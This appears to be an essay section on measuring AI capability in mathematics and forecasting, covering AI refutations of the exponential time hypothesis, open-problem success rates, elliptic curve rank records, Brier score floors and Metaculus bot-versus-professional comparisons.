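On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The main part of the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a constant times

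n × log log n / √(log n)

Since log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. It eventually falls below cn for any positive c, so the hypothesis is false. The fraction shrinks slowly, though. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be 66% of n for 2^100 variables and 13% of n for 2^10,000.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still low enough to refute ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider separately checked the formal statement and concluded that it correctly expresses the intended result for that bound.

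Anthropic had its own refutation, also formalized in Lean. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Few people had to understand either proof before experts accepted the result. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was finished, although he hadn't verified the proof himself. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts". A test that relied on human graders would have worked poorly here. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali later posted simpler proofs.

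A correct proof can still be useless in practice. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method will never beat existing programs for these problems. The refutation matters because it corrects what researchers believed about the limits of computation, but Lean can't measure how much that correction is worth.

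### What a list of solved problems leaves out

Solving a famous problem is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't provide a score. If two systems each solved ten open problems, but one tried 20 and the other tried 1,000, their success rates are 50% and 1%. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

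A much larger release in October covered 372 open problems that OpenAI's AI had solved, under 10% of those it tried, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). It must therefore have failed on more than 3,300. A full list of these problems would make a good benchmark for later models, which would have plenty of room to improve. The success rate also depends on who chose the problems, since a developer could raise it by picking ones that suit its model.

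There is no agreed scale of difficulty either. How long a problem has been open is a weak guide, since some problems stay open only because nobody has tried very hard. Some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the answers were already on the internet.

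Item response theory could estimate how difficult the problems are, but it needs several systems to try the same problems and some of them to fail. Published successes don't provide this data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. In November, they released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture, within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Because both companies succeeded each time, these results don't show which company's model is better.

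The amount of computation used for each success could distinguish between models. Token counts such as Anthropic's 14 million would allow a comparison, although one model may use far more computation per token than another.

### Unsolved problems as test items

If the problems are fixed in advance, failures can be counted as well as successes. First Proof is a series of such tests, each with ten research-level questions. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven right on the second batch in June 2026. With only ten questions, the sampling error on a score near 65% is about 15 percentage points, so a model that gets eight right may be no better than one that gets six.

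Epoch AI uses problems that nobody has solved. One of them, *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, requires a curve that would break a record. The system submits the curve's five coefficients and the coordinates of 30 points on it, and a program checks them. Epoch AI rates the problem "moderately interesting", so people still judge how much a solution matters.

Failure on an item like this is hard to interpret. Epoch AI acknowledges a small risk that no such curve exists, in which case even a perfect mathematician would fail. Once an item is solved, it can no longer test later models, because they can look up the published answer. This happened to this problem in August 2026.

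### What one more unit of rank measures

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), because 27 − 2 = 25. A line that just touches the curve there meets it again at another such point, (129/100, 383/1000). Drawing more lines through known points and reflecting the results produces infinitely many.

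On this curve, (3, 5) is enough to produce all the others, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. The record has risen quickly:

| Date | Rank at least | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 29 | Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 20, 2026 | 30 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| August 23, 2026 | 31 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
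| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

These claims are easy to check. The page *Rank ≥ 32* lists the latest curve with 32 points, and a computer can confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent. The curve might have more independent points, so the record is stated as "at least" 32. As theHigherGeometer (2026) notes, the rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

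Judging the system from the record it set is much harder. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt, but that both have extensive knowledge of the field. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the searches behind the 2026 records used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Epoch AI had hoped that an AI would solve its problem only through a useful new idea, but Quanta's account suggests that AI mostly helped people search further with Elkies's technique.

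An extra unit of rank doesn't represent any fixed amount of intelligence, even though rank has a true zero and is therefore a ratio scale for curves. Raising the record from 28 to 29 took 18 years, while raising it from 30 to 31 took three days. An increase could come from a better model, a human technique or a longer search, so the later record of 32 doesn't show that Elkies's team had a more capable AI system than Alpöge and Howell did.

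A fairer test would give several systems the same technique and the same computing budget, then compare the curves they found. The comparison needn't depend on rank alone. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, which lists the curve of rank at least 31 as *curve #302*, also ranks curves by measures of size, so a system can improve on an existing record by finding a smaller curve of the same rank.

Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, but researchers have found the limit in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, and researchers have long tried to lower the exponent. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Google DeepMind reduced it to 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that this is optimal for methods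 built from arithmetic operations. The writer had thought that 2.25 might be optimal but had never considered that there would be a proof. A far more capable system could now only tie this record, just as it could only draw against perfect play in chess.

### Forecasts and the floor of the Brier score

Forecasting covers a much wider range of subjects than mathematics. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the scores are:

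| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The best forecast is the true chance, and no forecaster can expect to score below 0.21. In general,

expected score = (forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

A forecaster can reduce only the first term. The second is the lowest expected score possible, which ranges from zero for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to, up to 0.25 for an event with an even chance. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on one set of questions may therefore be worse than one who scores 0.20 on a harder set.

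Nobody knows the true chances, so nobody knows exactly how close a forecaster is to the floor. Some of what looks like chance is also ignorance. Suppose a set of events all seem 70% likely, but a careful reading of public records would show that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. Someone who did that reading could expect a score of about 0.15. A superhuman forecaster might therefore score below what everyone else took to be the floor.

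When forecasters score close to the floor, telling them apart takes many questions. If every event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% beats one who always says 75% by only 0.0025 per question on average. That lead would reach twice its sampling error only after about 1,300 independent questions.

Most contests are much smaller. The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems, has about fifty questions. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that people took the top two places in one cup and an AI came third. He considered this a dead heat because luck plays such a large part. AFP reports that AI systems took the top two places in the following cup, but that result may not be much more informative than the first.

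### Professional forecasters against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus published the first four results below, and Ben Wilson reports the last in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026):

| Period | Bots' score relative to professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
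| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | statistical tie |

These scores use logarithms instead of the Brier formula. With a deficit of 20 points, if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a deficit of 0.26, the two forecasts would be almost identical. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, when Metaculus had 173 bots forecasting on 297 scored questions, so the summer result is unlikely to be due to chance.

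The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a second contest, between AI systems and people with excellent forecasting records.

Bots may match people's scores without matching their reasoning. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. The price combines many people's judgements, so a bot could do well by copying it. In *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster who consistently knew better than the market would score better, so the price isn't a human ceiling. But these results are a reason to compare bots with the market price as well as with individual people.

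*The copier line* also warns against comparing ForecastBench's published index across dates. The superforecasters' underlying score has stayed the same since July 2024, but their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference point used for rescaling had moved. Comparing the raw scores of systems that answered the same questions is safer.

### The cost of checkable answers

Human ability doesn't cap any of these results, but each kind covers a narrow field. A system that can refute ETH may not be able to predict an election, and one that can do both may not be able to manage a hospital.

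Choosing problems whose answers can be checked also favours current AI systems, which do worse on work where feedback is slow or unclear, such as designing a useful evaluation. A system could keep solving famous problems without getting much better at that kind of work.

Forecasting can test some of a system's ability to judge research plans. Testers could ask the system how likely a planned experiment is to find an effect of a certain size, then run the experiment and compare the forecast with the result. People wouldn't have to decide whether the plan is good or grade the system's judgement. But this only works if someone carries out the plan and the result arrives while the comparison still matters, so a forecast about 2060 can't be used to compare today's systems.
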